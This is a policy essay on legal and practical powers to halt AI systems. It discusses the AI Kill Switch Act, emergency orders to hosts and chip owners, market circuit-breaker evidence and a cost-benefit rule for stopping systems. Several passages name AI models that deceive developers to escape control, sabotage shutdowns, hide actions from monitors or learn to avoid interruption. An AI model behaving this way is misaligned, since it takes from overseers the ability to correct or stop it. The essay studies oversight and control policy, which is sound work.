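No American law written for AI lets a public authority halt a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report serious incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to escape control. Neither law specifies what the office receiving a report should do with it. The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September covers audits and internal controls but doesn't mention halting a system.

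An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The main federal proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the government would have no switch of its own. It would work as follows:

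1. Companies would have to keep the ability to refuse new requests, block accounts, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular abilities or shut the model down.
2. If a serious incident occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order a response in proportion to the danger. Possible triggers include a model that sabotages a shutdown or hides its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
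3. The company would carry out the order as soon as practicable, keep the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied.
4. Officials could check through audits and inspections.

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could then go to a federal appeals court. Penalties for defying an emergency order would reach $20 million a day.

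The bill would give stops a clear legal basis and allow partial measures, which the Fable order lacked. Yet it might not have covered either episode that made stopping AI a political issue in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that incidents during structured testing wouldn't count. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. In Fable's case, a user had found a way around its safeguards, which probably isn't a trigger either, since the listed triggers concern a model acting outside its developer's control.

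Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, far longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted. Perez adds that orders would go only to the company operating the model, would have no expiry date and wouldn't need to set conditions for the model's return. The revenue and training thresholds would also exempt most open-weight models and small agent developers. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes a critic who fears that companies would meet the government's minimum and then stop competing on safety.

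In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to introduce it again in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

### Power over hosts and chips

The largest gap in the law concerns the control points that advocates of steering care about most: the servers, chips and power supply that AI systems run on. Perez finds no AI law in force that lets an authority halt a system by giving orders to the owners of any of these. Stopping one agent may also require several owners to act together, and no law obliges them to.

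Voluntary cooperation can work for a while. When the Conficker worm began spreading to computers worldwide in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. A participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Voluntary cooperation may be enough when everyone sees the same threat and nobody loses much by helping. But a cloud company might well refuse to cut off a large customer on disputed evidence.

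Perez proposes a public emergency power over these companies, limited to serious and imminent harm. In each order, officials would state which activity must stop, why, and what must happen before service can resume. The order would expire soon unless they renewed it on fresh evidence, and affected companies could get a prompt review. Perez would also require hosts and developers to maintain the means of stopping a system, so that orders could be carried out.

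These terms would have improved the Fable order considerably. Anthropic would have known what evidence it had to answer and what would end the suspension, and outsiders could have judged whether the stop made sense. The same terms would also give the government a standing power over the infrastructure that most agents depend on, which is what opponents of central control fear. The prompt review would protect companies only if the officials conducting it can see the technical evidence and are willing to reject it.

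## When intervention does more harm than holding back

An authority that can legally stop an AI system can still do more damage by stopping it than by waiting. Stopping the system can interrupt something people depend on, move the activity elsewhere, trigger the behaviour that officials wanted to prevent, or entrench whoever stops it.

The most obvious harm from intervention is interrupted service. The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5, for example, cut off every legitimate user. The disruption can also spread well beyond the system at fault. Perez compares this to a railway, where halting one train delays others across the network. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, written by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, points out that most large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services. Shutting them all down to stop one agent would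 halt much of the business.

The same article reports that the British government rejected a proposed kill-switch law partly because blocking models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. Chip switches could likewise push AI work elsewhere if foreign customers refuse to buy chips that Washington can turn off. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, argued that the switches would also make American chips more expensive.

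Stopping a system too abruptly can cause harm. Perez notes that suddenly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. Perez also cites work by Orseau and Armstrong showing that software that learns by trial and error can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or even seek them, and that only some learning algorithms can be prevented from doing this.

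Intervention can entrench existing companies, a harm that takes longer to show. If a regulator responds to an accident by banning new purchasing agents for six months, the companies whose agents are already on sale keep their customers and face no new competitors. By the time the ban ends, they may have helped write the rules for everyone else. The wrong people could also gain access to the control itself. An opinion article in CyberScoop opposes the AI Kill Switch Act because compulsory shutdown controls could create new weaknesses in digital infrastructure.

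### China's circuit breaker

Stock exchanges have for decades automatically halted trading when prices move too far in a day, so they offer better evidence on triggering halts than AI does. The circuit breakers proposed for agent markets are named after these halts.

China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5 percent from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the times at which the breaker stopped trading.

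| Date | 5% halt | Trading resumed | 7% halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 4 January | 1:12 pm | 1:27 pm | 1:33 pm |
| Thursday 7 January | 9:42 am | 9:57 am | 9:58 am |

On Thursday 7 January, investors could trade for only about 13 minutes. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker from 8 January, after four trading days in which the market lost more than 10 percent of its value. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, the regulator said the breaker had amplified the market's swings. BOFIT adds that the same thresholds would have halted trading 20 times in the previous summer alone.

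Economists call the suspected cause a magnet effect. Suppose an investor needs to sell today and would lose 4 percent by having to hold the shares overnight. If the chance of a day-long halt is 10 percent, it is worth accepting a price up to 0.4 percent lower to sell now. If the chance rises to 60 percent, that figure rises to 2.4 percent. As more investors sell at lower prices, the index falls towards the threshold, which makes a halt more likely and gives others a reason to sell quickly. In China, only two percentage points separated the first halt from the second.

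Jian and colleagues looked for this effect in second-by-second prices of stock-index futures, which are contracts to trade the index at a later date. As the index neared a threshold, neither the chance of a further price fall nor ordinary volatility changed much, but sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, became significantly more likely. Traders also became more eager to trade immediately, while the supply of offers available to them stayed about the same. In a comparison period, the index moved far enough to have caused a halt, but there were no breakers, and distance from the threshold had no significant effect on jumps.

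Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, used more than 30 million observations of individual shares and found that prices tended to fall further as the market approached a halt. The day-long halt had a stronger effect than the 15-minute one, which makes sense because being unable to sell overnight is worse than being unable to sell for 15 minutes. Wang, Kim and colleagues also concluded that the halts made the market more volatile and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

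These results make it likely that the breaker worsened the falls, but they don't show that it caused them. Jian and colleagues' claim that there was no major economic news that week seems too strong. China's currency was falling, and investors expected a ban on share sales by large shareholders to expire on 8 January. Shanghai's main index also fell more than 5 percent on 11 January, when no breaker was in force.

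### The American halts of March 2020

Before the pandemic, American exchanges had halted the whole market only once, in 1997. The pandemic then set off four halts in ten days. According to Sidley (2020), a law firm, trading stopped for 15 minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time after the S&P 500 share index had fallen 7 percent. Prices fell further after the halts on the first three days, but the index did not reach the next threshold, a 13 percent fall, on any of the four.

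Researchers at WFE, the exchanges' industry group, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before these halts. This is the opposite of a magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt. On average, selling pressure eased after trading resumed. WFE represents the businesses that run circuit breakers, so it has an interest in showing that they work. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy is less sure, because prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold. However, the New York Stock Exchange reported that on three of the four days the market then stayed near the threshold for most of the session. Frightening news that was still arriving could also explain the faster falls.

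The gap between thresholds may explain much of the difference. An American investor who returned after the first halt knew the market would have to fall another six percentage points before it stopped again, and then only for 15 minutes. A Chinese investor was two percentage points from being locked in overnight. The American halt of October 1997 supports this explanation. Its thresholds were close to the Chinese ones, at falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow Jones index, or about 4.5 and 7.1 percent. The index reached the second threshold 25 minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. Jian and colleagues cite a study by Goldstein and Kavajecz of the New York exchange that month, which found evidence consistent with a magnet effect.

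The same thing could happen with AI agents. If a provider announces that it will suspend all purchasing agents for a day when orders reach a million, firms will hurry to place theirs once the total passes 900,000. Keeping the threshold secret would prevent the rush, but it would also remove the protection that published criteria give against arbitrary decisions. A better solution is to make the first halt short and set the threshold for the next one much higher, so that firms lose little by waiting.

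### The ban on deepwater drilling

The American drilling ban of 2010 shows the harm a broad halt does when the activity can't resume within minutes. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April, killing 11 people and starting a spill that lasted 87 days. In late May the government banned most drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells.

The judge who blocked the ban in June criticized it, and so did several engineers who had reviewed the government's safety report. The engineers said they had never endorsed a blanket ban. When the government issued a replacement ban in July, it gave further reasons, including one that applied to every rig, however safe: the response to the BP spill was using so many ships and so much equipment that nobody could have dealt properly with a second spill. The government ended this ban on 12 October, seven weeks early,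 after the well was sealed and new safety rules were in place.

In September 2010 a group of government agencies estimated that the ban would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf coast, down from an earlier official estimate of about 23,000, and reduce spending on drilling by about $1.8 billion. The job estimate fell partly because many rig operators kept their crews in the hope of returning to work soon. A halt therefore does less damage if people expect it to be short. Some owners did not wait, and Diamond Offshore moved one rig to Egypt and another to the Republic of Congo. Moving the rigs reduced the danger in the Gulf but transferred any risk from the rigs themselves to their new locations.

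Perez uses the drilling ban to illustrate how poorly courts and agencies handle a catastrophe that unfolds before anyone can gather the evidence. In May the government could not have known which rigs shared Deepwater Horizon's faults. Inspecting the riskiest rigs first and letting each one resume drilling once it passed might have cost less, but it would have required inspectors who understood what had gone wrong.

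### Finding the narrowest stop that works

In November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied similar reasoning to AI in *AI Kill Switches*. They explain that officials can intervene at many levels, from power and chips to networks and software, and can act narrowly or broadly at each one. For example, officials could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, or block one internet address or many. The broader the action, the more unrelated work it is likely to disrupt.

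Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to identify the source of an incident and the least disruptive action that would end it. They also want officials to establish who can take that action, how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. If a criminal is using a commercial model, closing one account may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, officials may need several broader measures at once, and greater disruption may be justified.

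The CSET article is a short explainer and puts no figures on the disruption. Its advice is easier to follow after a slow fraud than during a fast attack, because finding the narrowest stop takes time. ControlAI, which campaigns for AI kill switches, warns in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that just reaching the right people at another company could take hours or days. An authority could instead begin with a broad but brief halt and release unaffected users as soon as it knows more. Like automatic stops, this approach suits work that can wait an hour.

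### Acting early or waiting to learn

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to any new technology. Early on, people can easily change the technology but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose 50 firms let AI agents do their purchasing. A regulator could ban the practice with little disruption, but would have almost no evidence that the agents raise prices. Five years later, 50,000 firms use them, and economists have plenty of data. But a ban would now be much more disruptive, because the firms no longer employ people who know the suppliers, and their accounting software works only with agents.

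The case for acting early rests on this growing dependence. Paz argues that once a few companies dominate a market or everyone relies on the same infrastructure, change can become difficult or impossible, so the timing of a rule matters as much as its content. American officials, for example, allowed leaded petrol in the 1920s despite warnings from public-health experts, because they lacked proof of harm to the public. Countries then built refineries and engines around it, and Algeria, the last to stop selling it for cars, did so only in 2021. Controls also take time to build, which is a further reason not to wait for proof.

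The case for waiting is that early fears are often wrong, and a rule based on them can outlast the reason for it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs, because people might use it to produce disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. If withholding the model was a mistake, it did little harm because the restriction was temporary. A law requiring a licence for every model of that size would have been much harder to undo and would soon have covered thousands of harmless models.

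Collingridge recommended making decisions whose mistakes are easy to recognise and correct, rather than always acting early or always waiting. This favours trials, gradual releases and halts with an end date. It applies to decisions about using the technology as well as regulating it. For example, a company that keeps some of its purchasing staff will find it easier to stop using an AI purchasing agent that performs badly.

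### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple rule for deciding is to act when

p × L × e > C

Here p is the probability of harm if nobody acts, and L is the avoidable loss, meaning the damage that people couldn't prevent or repair by acting later. The intervention's effectiveness, e, is the share of that loss it would prevent, and C is its cost. If L is $200 million, e is 0.5 and C is $1 million, then acting is worthwhile when p is above 1 / (200 × 0.5), or 1 percent. Changing just one input can change that threshold a lot.

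| Change to the example | L | e | C | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.5 | 1 | 1% |
| The harm is permanent and ten times as large | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% |
| People can repair half the damage later | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 2% |
| Officials can reverse the halt within hours | 200 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25% |
| The halt also closes a busy hospital system | 200 | 0.5 | 20 | 20% |
| Four-fifths of the prevented harm happens elsewhere instead | 200 | 0.1 | 1 | 5% |

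Triggering and entrenchment each add an expected cost to the calculation. If the halt itself adds a 1 percent chance of the $200 million loss, the expected cost rises by $2 million and the threshold rises from 1 to 3 percent. If the halt instead leaves someone with a power that has a 5 percent chance of being abused, at a cost of $100 million, the expected cost rises by $5 million and the threshold rises from 1 to 6 percent.

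The drilling ban is a real example. The Deepwater Horizon disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion. Assuming the ban cost $1.8 billion and would have prevented any similar spill during its six months, it was worthwhile if the chance of one was above 2.8 percent. The Gulf had seen one such disaster in roughly 30 years of deepwater drilling, which suggests a chance of about 1.7 percent in any six months. On these figures, the ban was justified only if the explosion was evidence that drilling was more dangerous than its record suggested. The figures are crude, since companies postponed much of the spending rather than losing it, and BP's bill doesn't cover all the damage. But they show how a judge and a minister could reasonably disagree about the ban.

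False alarms lower p, because p is the probability of danger once an alarm has been raised. Suppose 100 of 100,000 agent sessions are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. It raises 5,085 alarms, of which 1.8 percent are real. Stopping every flagged session is still worthwhile in the original example, because 1.8 percent is above the 1 percent threshold. If the monitor flags 10 percent of harmless sessions instead, only 0.9 percent of alarms are real, and stopping every flagged session does more harm than good. Frequent false alarms can also make stops less effective over time. If users tire of the interruptions and find ways around the monitor, so that e falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold doubles to 2 percent, and stopping every flagged session does more harm than good even at the 5 percent false alarm rate.

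The rule so far compares acting with doing nothing, but officials can also wait. Suppose they will know in a month whether the danger is real, but by then a stop would be only 30 percent effective and would cost $3 million, because more people will depend on the system. Acting now gains 100p − 1 on average, in millions of dollars. Waiting and then acting only if the danger is real gains p × (200 × 0.3 − 3), or 57p. Acting now is better only if p is above about 2.3 percent. Between 1 and 2.3 percent, a stop is better than never acting but worse than waiting a month. The case for acting early depends on how much less effective and more expensive a stop becomes with delay. If neither changed, waiting would always be better unless the danger was certain.

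### Where the two sides dispute the inputs

Neither side can calculate p for the worst harms, because those harms haven't happened. Advocates of intervention point to the attack on Hugging Face as a warning. Their opponents can reply that it came from a test with reduced safeguards. Both points are correct, and estimates of p for ordinary agents could reasonably differ by a factor of a hundred depending on which one is given more weight.

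Advocates also tend to assume a larger L. If the loss could reach $2 trillion, the original example justifies acting on a chance of one in a million, so almost any fear would be enough. But anyone who counts very unlikely catastrophes as a reason to intervene must also count those that the power to intervene could cause. If giving people control of the switch adds a one-in-a-million chance of an equally large disaster, such as a seizure of power, the expected cost rises by $2 million and the threshold for acting triples.

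Effectiveness is easier to investigate. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) report in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that in two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They also conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully order a power cut. They think officials would most want one for a moderately dangerous system on hardware they can identify, but that even then grid disconnection is at best a weak backstop. A regulator who assumes an effectiveness of 0.9 when the true value is 0.1 will set the probability threshold for acting nine times too low.

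The dispute over how much harm intervention does is partly about who can observe that harm. Hayek's argument about local knowledge applies here, because a regulator may know how many accounts it suspended but not what their owners were doing. Users, however, have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Delay makes both problems worse, since officials who act on old information can overcorrect.

Officials can at least learn from experience how much harm an intervention does and how well it works. After the trading halts of March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange proposed joining regular industry-wide tests of the circuit breakers. An amended proposal published by the SEC, the American markets regulator, would also require the exchanges to analyse any future market-wide halt and recommend improvements. Similar reports after AI shutdowns could record what stopped, what moved elsewhere and who lost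 work, so that the next official has better numbers to put into the rule.
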